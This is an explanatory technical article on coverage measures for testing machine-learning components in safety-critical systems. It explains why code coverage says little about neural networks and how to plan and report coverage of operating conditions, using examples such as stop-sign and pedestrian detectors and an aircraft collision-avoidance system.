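# Coverage measures for safety testing of machine-learning components

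## What a coverage figure counts and what a safety argument needs from it

A coverage measure starts from a list of things that a system's tests should exercise and gives the percentage that they did exercise. Engineers have long used such measures to judge whether they have tested safety-related software enough. For ordinary software, the list usually comes from the program's code. Deriving the list from code does not work for machine learning, because testers can learn little from a learned component's code about how the component behaves. They therefore draw up other lists, and the meaning of the percentage depends on which list they chose.

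### Components that learn from data

The behaviour of a machine-learning component comes from data. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, describes ordinary software as deductive, because programmers write its rules, and machine learning as inductive, because a learning procedure generates the rules from examples. Many machine-learning components are neural networks, which consist of connected layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs using weights that are adjusted during training, and passes the result to the next layer.

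In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with a label y. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the labels as the output of an unknown function f, so that y = f(x). Training looks for a function h that approximates f and also works on inputs outside the training set. The paper's running example is a component that finds road signs in video from a car's camera, where x is a frame and y gives a box around each sign and the sign's type. One high-definition frame holds more than six million numbers, so any collection of frames is a tiny sample of the possible ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data specifies what the component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete. Where the data has gaps, safety depends on the assumption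 of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs.

Paterson and colleagues divide the data for a model into three sets. The development team trains and tunes the model on development data. It then compares candidate models on internal test data, and may go back for another round of development. Verification data is used only after the team has judged a model fit for release, and people independent of the team should collect and manage it. Independence matters because a team that repeatedly picks the model with the best score on the internal test data is indirectly fitting the model to that data.

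Usage differs slightly between sources. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) calls the three sets training, test and verification data, and allows the verification set to overlap the others. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be disjoint from the learning data. The stricter rule is better for coverage evidence, because an image used in training can count towards coverage of "heavy fog" while showing almost nothing about how the model performs on foggy images it has not seen.

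Paterson and colleagues also want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so it will usually not be representative of the mix of conditions in use.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Industries such as nuclear power, rail and air traffic control have relied on such cases, called safety cases, for years. In a safety case, a claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is something one can inspect, such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

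In the stop-sign example, a car that misses a sign may enter a junction at speed, so Paterson and colleagues set a safety requirement that the detector correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres. They combine this with requirements on false detections and on position, and translate the set into a threshold that developers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a single score for how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The claim that test results show the threshold is met then depends on separate sub-claims that the model meets the threshold on the verification data, that the test platform sufficiently resembles the operational one, and that the verification data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the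 operating context.

Coverage figures are evidence for that last sub-claim, that the test data are sufficient. A safety argument needs them because even excellent test results support the sub-claim about the threshold without showing whether there were enough of the right data.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates two claims about each use of evidence, that the evidence purports to show something and that it is trustworthy. For a coverage report, the second claim depends on such things as whether the images filed under "heavy fog" do show heavy fog, and whether the tests ran on the version of the model that will go into the vehicle. The paper notes that "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive", and the checking has to stop at some point.

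### Items exercised over items required

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, the international standards for software testing, supplies the usual definition. As AKIT's *test coverage (1)*, an entry in an Estonian online glossary, quotes it, coverage is the degree, as a percentage, to which test cases have exercised specified test coverage items. In symbols:

coverage = (coverage items exercised ÷ coverage items required) × 100%

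A coverage item is one thing that the measure requires a test to exercise. In the draft of the series' part on test techniques (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2020), the tester first builds a test model, which describes the testable aspects of the thing under test, then identifies coverage items in that model, and then writes test cases to exercise them. Different test models give different items, so the draft lists twenty coverage measures.

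A coverage figure depends heavily on which items the tester chooses to count. Paterson and colleagues describe the surroundings of a road sign by six features: rain (four levels), fog (four), glare angle (four), ambient light (three), obscuration of the sign (three) and damage to it (three). Requiring each single value to appear in the tests gives 21 items, requiring every pair of values from two different features gives 183, and requiring every full combination gives 1,728. Suppose a test set has four images, each with a different level of rain, fog and glare, and together they show every level of the other three features. This test set covers all 21 single values but only four of the 1,728 full combinations.

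| Items required | Number required | Most that four images can exercise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 183 | 60 | 33% |
| Full combinations | 1,728 | 4 | 0.2% |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same four images. A report of "100% coverage of environmental conditions" is therefore almost meaningless unless the reader knows which items were counted.

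The denominator can also change. Paterson and colleagues require data only for each viable combination, so somebody has to decide which of the 1,728 combinations are viable, and excluding an untested one raises the percentage without any new tests. It therefore helps to fix the items, exclusions and target before testing (planned coverage) and to report afterwards the share that the tests reached (achieved coverage).

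### Coverage and pass rate

*Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the part of the series on general concepts, defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. Running the inputs is enough to exercise a coverage item, but whether the test passes depends on comparing the actual result with the expected one. Coverage and pass rate thus have different numerators and denominators, and either can be high while the other is low.

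In an invented example, a team lists ten combinations of weather and light and tests a sign detector on 1,000 images, 990 in clear daylight and 10 in light rain. The detector is right on 985, so the pass rate is 98.5%, and the coverage is two combinations out of ten, or 20%. A second team spreads 1,000 images evenly over all ten combinations, and the detector is right on 700. The second result is worse for the detector but is much better evidence, because the second team knows which combinations the detector fails in, while the first team has no results for eight of the ten.

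The first team's fifteen errors could include all ten of its images of light rain. Light rain would still count as covered, and the overall pass rate would still look excellent, even though the detector had failed on every image of it. Learned components are particularly prone to this problem because their requirements tend to be statistical. A threshold such as a mean average precision of 0.90 applies to a whole data set, so good results in common conditions can outweigh failures in a rare one. A reviewer needs results for each coverage item as well as the total.

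In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) count a combination of conditions as covered once a single data point from an executed scenario falls inside it, regardless of what the system did there. They relate this to an older model by Voas, in which a test exposes a software fault only if it executes the faulty location, the execution corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Covering a combination meets only the first of these requirements. They conclude that coverage is a prerequisite for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

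A pass can also mislead, because every verdict depends on a test oracle, whatever decides whether an output is correct. For camera images the oracle is usually a hand-drawn label, and the National Academies point out that annotators omit bounding boxes, place them badly and assign the wrong class. If both the annotator and the detector miss a half-hidden stop sign, the test passes.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists this oracle problem among the major limitations of traditional testing when applied to machine learning, and names metamorphic testing as a common response. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as expected. For example, adding a little haze to a photograph should not keep a detector from finding a stop sign. The method needs no label, but a detector that misses the sign in both versions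 will pass.

### Four families of measure

The Safety Critical Systems Club expects coverage measures for learned components to take two perspectives, one on the input domain and one on the algorithm's internal features. The measures can be divided more finely into four families by what they count.

| Family | What it counts | An item for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parts of the model's interior | One neuron, which some test image must activate |
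| Black-box | Classes or combinations of inputs and outputs | A damaged sign against a bright background |
| Model-data | Matches between test data and training data | A combination of image attributes found in the training set |
| Operating conditions | Combinations of conditions that the system should work in | Heavy rain, darkness, sign 10% obscured |

Neuron coverage is the best-known white-box measure. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines it as the number of activated neurons divided by the total number of neurons in the network, where a neuron is activated if its output exceeds zero. Its inventors took the idea from statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests counting the branches that the verification data reaches in each tree. It also cautions that activation-based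 measures are not directly equivalent to the code measures they resemble.

Black-box measures need no access to the component's internals. A tester can group inputs that the component should treat alike, or list the outputs it can produce, and count how many of these groups or outputs the tests reach. The groups and outputs remain valid when developers retrain the model, even though retraining can change which neurons an image activates.

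Black-box measures overlap with measures of operating-condition coverage, because operating conditions such as rain are often visible in the inputs. Operating-condition coverage takes its list of what to cover from a declaration of where and when the system is allowed to operate, while a black-box measure can use any description of inputs and outputs, including properties such as image contrast that nobody would put in such a declaration.

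Here, a model-data measure is one that compares test data with training data, either directly or as the model represents them. The term "model-data" is less settled than the others, since no standard appears to define "model-data coverage" and measures of this kind go by several names. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) applied what they call combinatorial coverage to both training and test sets of handwritten digits. They used it to select test sets that stress a model, training sets that lead to robust performance, and data for adapting a model to a new domain. The Safety Critical Systems Club places a related idea, coverage of the feature space inside one layer of a network, under the input domain. It notes that covering this space is not sufficient alone because the space depends on the training data.

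### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system that operates only on freeways, during daytime and in good weather. Such a system should also recognise when it has left its ODD, perhaps by using satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for darkness, fog or rain. If that check relies on a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong.

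In aviation the ODD can attach to the learned component itself. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, treats it as the operating conditions of the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the trained model. Stefani and colleagues work with VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Five variables make up its ODD:

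- the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own, from −1,500 to 1,500 feet
- the vertical rate of one's own aircraft, from −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute
- the vertical rate of the other aircraft, over the same range
- the time to the closest point of approach, from 0 to 60 seconds
- the previous advisory

The aviation ODD is already mostly numerical. The road ODD is in words, so someone must decide, for example, how much drizzle still counts as good weather before measuring coverage. In both cases, the tester then divides each condition into ranges or categories. A cell combines one range or category from each condition, and the cells are the coverage items. Ordinary operation inside the ODD with everything working is nominal. Faults, degraded inputs, rare hazardous events, hostile inputs and departures from the ODD are off-nominal. They need their own coverage items because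 a test set can fill every nominal cell without including a sensor fault.

### Which relevant conditions were never tried?

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that a system containing AI does its job safely and dependably throughout its declared operating conditions. Test results are evidence only about the conditions that occurred in the tests. The list of required items that no test exercised is therefore more useful than the coverage percentage. Stefani and colleagues compute the ratio of covered to required cells, print the missing cells, turn them into new scenarios, run those scenarios and measure again. They accept the result only when the ratio reaches 1.

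Paterson and colleagues, however, expect complete coverage to be out of reach for most real-world systems. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Stefani and colleagues divide a handful of variables into a finite number of cells and remove combinations that are provably infeasible or non-critical before counting. A coverage ratio of 1 is then attainable and means that at least one test fell in every remaining cell. Paterson and colleagues consider a camera on an open road, where no list of features captures everything that can appear in a frame.

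An unexercised item is a reason to doubt that the test data suffices, so the team cannot reasonably leave it hidden in an average coverage figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls such a reason a defeater and describes several ways to deal with one, which also apply to coverage gaps. The team can supply new evidence by running the missing test. It can add claims to the argument, for instance that the vehicle does not drive in fog. Or it can judge that the doubt does not apply, because the combination cannot occur, and record why.

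A coverage measure can show gaps only among the conditions that somebody listed as relevant. The National Academies stress that systems on open roads will meet new kinds of object and vehicle even while they remain inside their operational design domain (ODD).

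## Measuring code coverage, and why it says little about a learned function

A code coverage tool records which of a program's statements and branches run during the tests and reports the share that did. Safety standards called for these figures long before neural networks were used in cars and aircraft, and a team whose system contains a network will usually have to produce them too. Full coverage of the code that implements the network is easy to reach, since a single input can run all of it.

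### Statements, branches and conditions

Branch coverage works like statement coverage but counts branches, and an "if" has one branch for true and one for false. Aviation uses a similar measure, decision coverage, which requires every true-or-false expression to take both values, even one that does not control an "if".

Statement coverage is a weak requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a program that should divide z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the same test would still run the division and pass.

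Branch coverage catches more errors but can miss mistakes in expressions with several parts. Suppose a car should brake if its camera or its radar reports an obstacle. A test in which only the camera reports an obstacle and another in which neither sensor does would cover both branches, but a program that ignored the radar would pass both tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. A condition is a single true-or-false part of an expression, and MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the braking rule:

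| Test | Camera reports obstacle | Radar reports obstacle | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the camera's report, and tests 2 and 3 differ only in the radar's. The outcome changes in both cases, and a program that ignored the radar would fail test 2.

An expression with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ tests for every combination. A very few expressions in the airborne software that Hayhurst and colleagues describe have as many as 36 conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions takes about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second, while 37 can be enough for MC/DC. But the smaller set of tests can miss faults. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of the two" instead of "or", all three tests in the table would pass with full MC/DC,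 and the car would not brake when both sensors reported the obstacle.

Most tools measure coverage by inserting probes into the program. Since the probes alter the program, testers usually run the same tests with and without them and compare the results. A coverage report should state whether the tool counted source code or object code, which is what the compiler makes from the source. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that execute every statement in logic-heavy source code may cover 75% or less of the object code.

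### What unexecuted code reveals

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Like its predecessor DO-178B, it requires statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage at levels A and B, and MC/DC at level A only. *SWE-189*, NASA's handbook entry on code coverage, similarly suggests 100% statement and decision coverage for the two highest classes of software and 100% MC/DC for the highest, and leaves each project to agree on the other targets.

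Under DO-178C, testers write their tests from the requirements and only afterwards look at which code the tests ran. The order matters. If the programmer forgot to implement a requirement that braking must stop when the driver presses the accelerator, tests written from the code could reach 100% coverage without exposing the omission, because coverage counts only code that exists. A tester who works from the code also tends to accept whatever it outputs as the expected result.

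If every test passes and some code has still not run, there are three possible explanations, which Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, set out:

- The code is right, but nobody wrote down the requirement that it fulfils.
- The software contains behaviour that it does not need.
- The code and the requirements are both right, but a test is missing.

Suppose the tests never run a branch that halves the braking force below 10 km/h. If the car needs gentler braking at low speed, the team should add the requirement and a test for it. If a programmer left the branch in from an earlier vehicle, the team should remove it. NASA has a separate category for deactivated code, which is there on purpose but runs only in other configurations. A project may keep such code but should make sure it does not run by accident.

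MC/DC can also expose an error in code that has passed all its tests. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer typed B in place of A, so the code computes "B and (B xor C)". Four tests written from the requirement all pass and give full statement and decision coverage. But in the faulty code the effect of "xor" shows only when B is true, so the tests lack a case that MC/DC needs. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter.

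In all these cases the coverage result is useful because specific parts of the code implement specific behaviours, so if a branch did not run, nobody has tested the behaviour it implements.

### A network of three neurons

In a neural network this correspondence breaks down, and a very small network is enough to show how. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has three neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

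h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call this replacement a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A programmer would normally write the calculation once and repeat it for every neuron, with the weights in a separate table of data:

```
for each neuron i:
    z = w1[i] * x1 + w2[i] * x2 + b[i]
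    if z > 0:
        h[i] = z
    else:
        h[i] = 0
```

With the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the program does the following:

| Neuron | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Constant | z | Branch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | if | 1 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | else | 0 |
| h3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | else | 0 |

One input has run every statement and both branches. It has also achieved full MC/DC, because the only decision has a single condition, which has been both true and false. But the test doesn't show how the function behaves when x2 is larger than x1, or when the two add up to more than 1.

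Changing the weight on x1 in the first neuron from 1 to 5 changes the function the network computes. For the input (1, 2), for example, h1 goes from 0 to 3. For the input (1, 0), the first neuron still takes the "if" branch and the other two still take "else", so coverage is still 100%. A change that made all three sums positive at (1, 0) would lower coverage, because the "else" branch would not run. In a network with thousands of neurons, however, almost any input makes some sums positive and others negative, so a trained pedestrian detector and the same network with random weights would get the same coverage from the same photograph.

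The percentage also depends on how the programmer wrote the calculation, even though every version computes the same function. With a separate "if" for each neuron, the code has six branches. The input (1, 0) runs three of them, which is 50% coverage, and adding the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) raises coverage to 100%. If the programmer calls a built-in "max" function instead, the code has no branches and any single input covers it.

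*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a similar split for MC/DC, with full coverage trivial for networks that use tanh, a smooth function that needs no "if", and intractable for networks that use ReLU. The ReLU result can hold only if testers treat every neuron as a separate decision, because when neurons share one "if" in the code, one input is enough for full coverage. Researchers have since developed versions of MC/DC for neurons, which Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) survey in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, but these don't measure code coverage.

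### Why the reasoning does not carry over

Specialists in aviation software have reached the same conclusion about networks of realistic size. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) write that structural coverage measures lose their "discriminatory power" on neural networks, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test case can yield 100% coverage. One image and 100,000 varied images can both score 100%, so a reviewer cannot use the score to tell a thorough test set from a poor one.

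Kuhn (2021), in *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, states that MC/DC cannot be used for neural networks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, find that developers can meet the coverage objectives of DO-178C for a network, but that the results are not representative of how it behaves. The second account is more accurate. The practical danger is that a team can truthfully report 100% MC/DC to a reviewer who assumes it means the same as it does for ordinary software.

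Ashmore and Banks, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, find that code coverage fails for neural networks because the networks have none of the four properties that make it work for ordinary software.

Ordinary software starts from a complete set of requirements, but networks are often used for tasks where nobody can write one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They also estimate how much the lack of a specification matters by checking which testing methods in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, would still apply. If engineers could interpret the model but had no specification, about half the methods would still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, compared with 97% if they had a specification but could not interpret the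 model.

Some networks have good specifications, though. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers can specify because they already know how to build it by conventional means. Ashmore and Banks's finding on requirements is too broad for such networks.

Engineers also break down the requirements for ordinary software until each one is small enough to code. For a stop-sign detector, they can derive a threshold on the model's accuracy from a requirement on the car, but they can't go on to write a requirement for a single weight. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace the values of the weights to particular functions of the model.

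The most damaging difference is that a network's structure is not closely linked to its behaviour, even when its specification is excellent. In the braking program, one branch handles the radar, whereas a network uses the same few lines of code for every output, and its weights distinguish one behaviour from another. A tester therefore can't find an unneeded behaviour, such as treating a red balloon as a stop sign, by looking for unexecuted code.

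The remaining property, efficient measurement, is easier to achieve. Ashmore and Banks observe that highly optimised hardware may not give access to the activations of individual neurons. This is a problem for neuron coverage, but code coverage can still be measured efficiently. Testers can also record the activations on a workstation, provided they show that the network behaves the same way there as in the vehicle.

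A network's weights could be tested as data under DO-178C's rules for files that change how a program behaves, such as configuration tables. Developers must verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues judge feasible for small, simple tables but impossible for a large network. Their own proposal is limited to level D, where the standard does not require structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first American test case, also at level D, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

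The planned international standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, goes one level higher. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first release in mid-2026, covering only levels C and D. DO-178C stays in force for the software that implements the model, so a level C project would still have to report statement coverage for that software, and a single input might be enough to meet that requirement.

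Ashmore and Banks conclude that current coverage measures for networks cannot give the confidence that requirements-based coverage gives for ordinary software. But they think other techniques, including tests that cover the input, operational, failure and adversarial domains, can partly meet the same aims.

### The code around the model

A learned component comes with a lot of ordinary software. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), developers typically re-engineer a trained model for deployment together with its data pipeline, then integrate it with components that do not use machine learning. Dmitriev and colleagues say that DO-178C applies to these traditional components without modification, and coverage of their code has its usual meaning.

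In the stop-sign detector, pre-processing code crops and rescales each camera frame before the network receives it. This code may have a branch for damaged frames, and if all the test images are intact, branch coverage will show that the branch never ran. Post-processing code removes duplicate boxes and discards detections with a low score. An error there can make the car miss a sign that the network found. Coverage will not expose every error in the pre-processing and post-processing code. For example, pre-processing code that swaps the red and blue channels in every frame can still have full coverage, and only a comparison with the expected pixels will reveal the fault.

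The inference engine is the program that carries out the network's arithmetic. Full coverage of it shows little about what the network learned, but gaps in coverage can reveal code the network doesn't use. Suppose a general-purpose engine supports fifty types of layer and the detector uses four. Most of the engine will not run in any test, and the team must decide whether to remove the unused parts or keep them as deactivated code. Testers also need to compare the engine's outputs with those of the model as trained. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that this comparison must be done on the integrated system or software, because testing the items individually cannot show that the outputs match.

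Code coverage is perhaps most useful for monitors, which are programs that watch the system in operation and step in when something goes wrong, for example when a vehicle leaves its permitted area. Goodloe notes that a monitor needs a specification to check against. It can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a set boundary, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird. A monitor with such a specification has the properties that the network lacks. Its most important branches rarely run in normal driving, so tests made up of ordinary journeys may miss them, and branch coverage will show that they were missed.

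A team should therefore report coverage of this code separately from coverage of the network's own code. The network's code easily reaches 100%, so averaging the two could hide an untested branch in the monitor.

### Decision trees

Decision trees are an exception because their branches are what the model has learned. At each branch, a tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold, and the results lead to a leaf that gives the output. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, turn trees into ordinary programs so that they can apply conventional program analysis to them. Retraining a tree on different data changes the "if" statements in its program.

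In *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures*, Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2025) define decision tree coverage as the requirement that the tests reach every leaf at least once. They trained a tree on the Iris data set, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The tree has eight decisions and nine leaves, so there are nine coverage items. One decision is whether the petal width is at most 1.75. A second criterion adds tests just above or just below such thresholds, where a small error in the threshold would change the result.

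An unreached leaf matters because it is a rule that the model will apply in use but that no test has tried. The tester may need to test another flower, or may discover that training created the leaf to fit one mislabelled example. Still, no written requirement settles which is the case, so the tester has to judge whether the rule makes sense. People can at least read the rule, unlike the weights of a network.

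Branch coverage of a decision tree depends on how the software stores the tree. Silveira and colleagues used scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, which keeps the thresholds and the links between nodes as data. A program that walks through such a table needs only one loop and one "if", so a single flower could give full branch coverage, just as one input did for the three neurons. Testers must therefore count the leaves of the tree itself, or generate code in which every decision has its own "if".

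The evidence that leaf coverage leads to better tests is indirect. Silveira and colleagues used trees to select test data from 16 data sets, but ran the tests on a different kind of model, which classifies an input by the most similar training examples. They counted a test set as more effective if the model scored worse on it, and concluded that their criteria help testers find inputs that lower performance. Some inputs near thresholds had values unlikely to occur in the original data, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

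Coverage is even less informative for forests of trees. A forest of 100 trees with nine leaves each has 900 leaves, and a modest test set might reach them all. But the forest's output depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches across all the trees, and the tests will cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

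## Planning coverage and reporting what was achieved

A code coverage tool takes its denominator from the program, so testers have little say in it. For a learned component, the team writes the list of coverage items itself. If it does so after testing, the list tends to match whatever tests it happened to run. The remedy is a coverage plan, a dated document in which the team fixes the items, exclusions and target in advance. The work then goes in this order:

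1. State the claim that the coverage figure will support.
2. List the coverage items.
3. Justify each exclusion.
4. Set the standard for counting an item as covered.
5. Set the target.
6. Name the test oracle.
7. Freeze the plan.
8. Run the tests.
9. Report the result for every planned item.
10. Close each gap.

### From the claim to a list of cells

A hypothetical carmaker wants to claim that its camera-based detector finds pedestrians up to 80 metres away in all the light and weather the car drives in. The team plans to cover light, weather and distance in its tests, and adds occlusion because half-hidden pedestrians are harder to detect.

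| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, fog |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, partly hidden |
| Distance | Up to 20 m, 20–50 m, 50–80 m |

This gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 cells.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, shows how to link such a list to the claim. One requirement is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The test specification therefore lists pedestrians closer than 50 metres as a separate slice of the verification data, next to the requirement's number, so readers can check whether any requirement lacks a slice.

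The team also has to say where dusk ends and night begins. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), the road-vehicle standard on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, requires well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leaves such boundaries to other standards or to expert judgment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks for an argument supporting the chosen levels.

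### Exclusions

The team excludes fog at 50–80 metres, which removes six cells (three light levels times two occlusion levels) and leaves 66. This exclusion would be justified if the car limited its speed in fog so that it could always stop within 50 metres. It would then depend on the speed limiter, which needs its own tests. The camera's inability to see that far in fog would not justify the exclusion, since the pedestrian would still be there.

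Stefani and colleagues take an exclusion for the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance system from physics. They count two aircraft as in conflict if they pass within 100 feet of each other vertically. Their own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so with t seconds to go, a conflict is possible only if the altitude difference is at most

100 + (3,200 ÷ 60) × t feet.

At 10 seconds the limit is about 633 feet, and every cell beyond it is excluded. Together with a rule that removes cells where the aircraft are already moving apart, this reduces 192,000 cells to 76,416. Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62%, because the exclusions removed more than two thirds of the cells that the data had reached. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to have been chosen to raise the percentage.

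The limit holds only if the other aircraft flies level, as it did in all their scenarios. If it can climb or descend just as fast, the limit at 10 seconds rises to about 1,167 feet, and the plan has to include many of the excluded cells again. The plan should therefore record the level-flight assumption beside the exclusion.

Teams can also check exclusions against data. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021), from a Japanese national research institute, describes a trial on about 2,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. The developers listed eight combinations they thought impossible, such as rain on a dry road or a pedestrian on the carriageway of a highway. Six of the eight appeared in the images. AIST suggests labelling errors as one cause and advises removing such images from the training data. Some labels may well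 be wrong, but roads are still dry when rain starts, and people do walk on highways after a breakdown. Excluding pedestrians on highways would remove one of the most dangerous situations a pedestrian detector can face. If an "impossible" cell contains data, the team should look at the images before deciding whether to exclude it.

### What counts as a covered cell

The team plans at least 30 samples in each of the 66 cells, or 1,980 in total. This is stricter than the single data point that Stefani and colleagues accept, but 30 samples may still be too few to establish a detection rate for a single cell.

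The team must also define what counts as one sample. SMIRK's camera records ten frames a second, so a pedestrian who stays in view for three seconds produces 30 almost identical frames. If every frame counted, a single walk across the road could fill a cell. AIST's proposal for rare conditions has a milder form of this problem. It adds the frames from one second before and one second after an existing image, which triples the number of images but adds no new situations. The team in the example therefore counts encounters and takes one frame from each.

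Even separate encounters can be too alike. The verification data in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes 616 scenarios for each simulated figure, but only one figure is a woman, and she always wears the same business clothes. All results for the "female pedestrians" slice therefore come from this one figure. A plan can guard against this by setting a minimum number of different people and places.

Samples can also bunch together inside a cell. Thirty pedestrians at 22 metres would fill the 20–50 metre band without testing the detector at 50 metres, where it is more likely to fail. To address this, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires at least one test at the upper and lower boundary of each range where feasible, in addition to a minimum number of tests per cell.

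A sample counts toward coverage only if it was not used in training, its label has passed a check, and the test ran on the model version intended for release.

### Target, oracle and freeze

The target in the example is all 66 cells. A target of 90% would let the team miss any six cells, which could be every cell for snow at night. Somebody outside the test team should approve any lower target. NASA has a similar rule for code coverage in its lower classes of software, where the engineering technical authority at each centre approves the agreed value. Off-nominal conditions, such as a dirty lens, need a separate list and target.

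The oracle also belongs in the plan, because the choice of oracle can change the result. SMIRK's developers compare the detector's box around a pedestrian with the box in the label. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover together, and accept a detection if the result is at least 0.5. In one of their images, the detector found the pedestrian but scored only 0.3, apparently because a single visible pixel below the arm had stretched the labelled box. This detection counts as an error, although braking would have been right if the pedestrian had been in the car's path. A team that chose the threshold after seeing such images could turn many errors into passes.

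The team freezes the plan by giving it a version number and a date. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects the test environment, including the test cases, to be under configuration management to prevent arbitrary changes. Hawkins and colleagues require a verification log that lists the tests, the reason for each, and the steps taken to keep verification data away from the developers. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification. The team can still change a frozen plan, but each change needs a new version and a reason, and the result under the old version stays in the report.

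### Three percentages from one set of tests

After testing, 60 of the 66 cells in the pedestrian example have at least one sample, and 54 have the planned 30.

| What the team counts | Cells counted | Cells in the denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with 30 samples or more | 54 | 66 | 81.8% |
| Cells with at least one sample | 60 | 66 | 90.9% |
| Cells with at least one sample, out of the cells seen | 60 | 60 | 100% |

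Achieved coverage is 81.8%, because the team planned 30 samples per cell. Reporting 90.9% as a second figure is useful for distinguishing cells with too little data from cells with none. The 100% figure is false because its denominator includes only the cells the test set reached, and any test set would score 100% that way.

A team can also get a false 100% by measuring the wrong kind of coverage. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues for automated driving: the share of the operational design domain that recorded scenarios cover, and the share of the recorded driving data that fits a catalogue of scenario categories. In the example, every image fits one of the 66 cells, so the second measure would give 100% even if all the images showed a clear day. A team can use this measure to check whether the catalogue is adequate, but should not present it as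 coverage of the operating conditions.

### Closing the gaps

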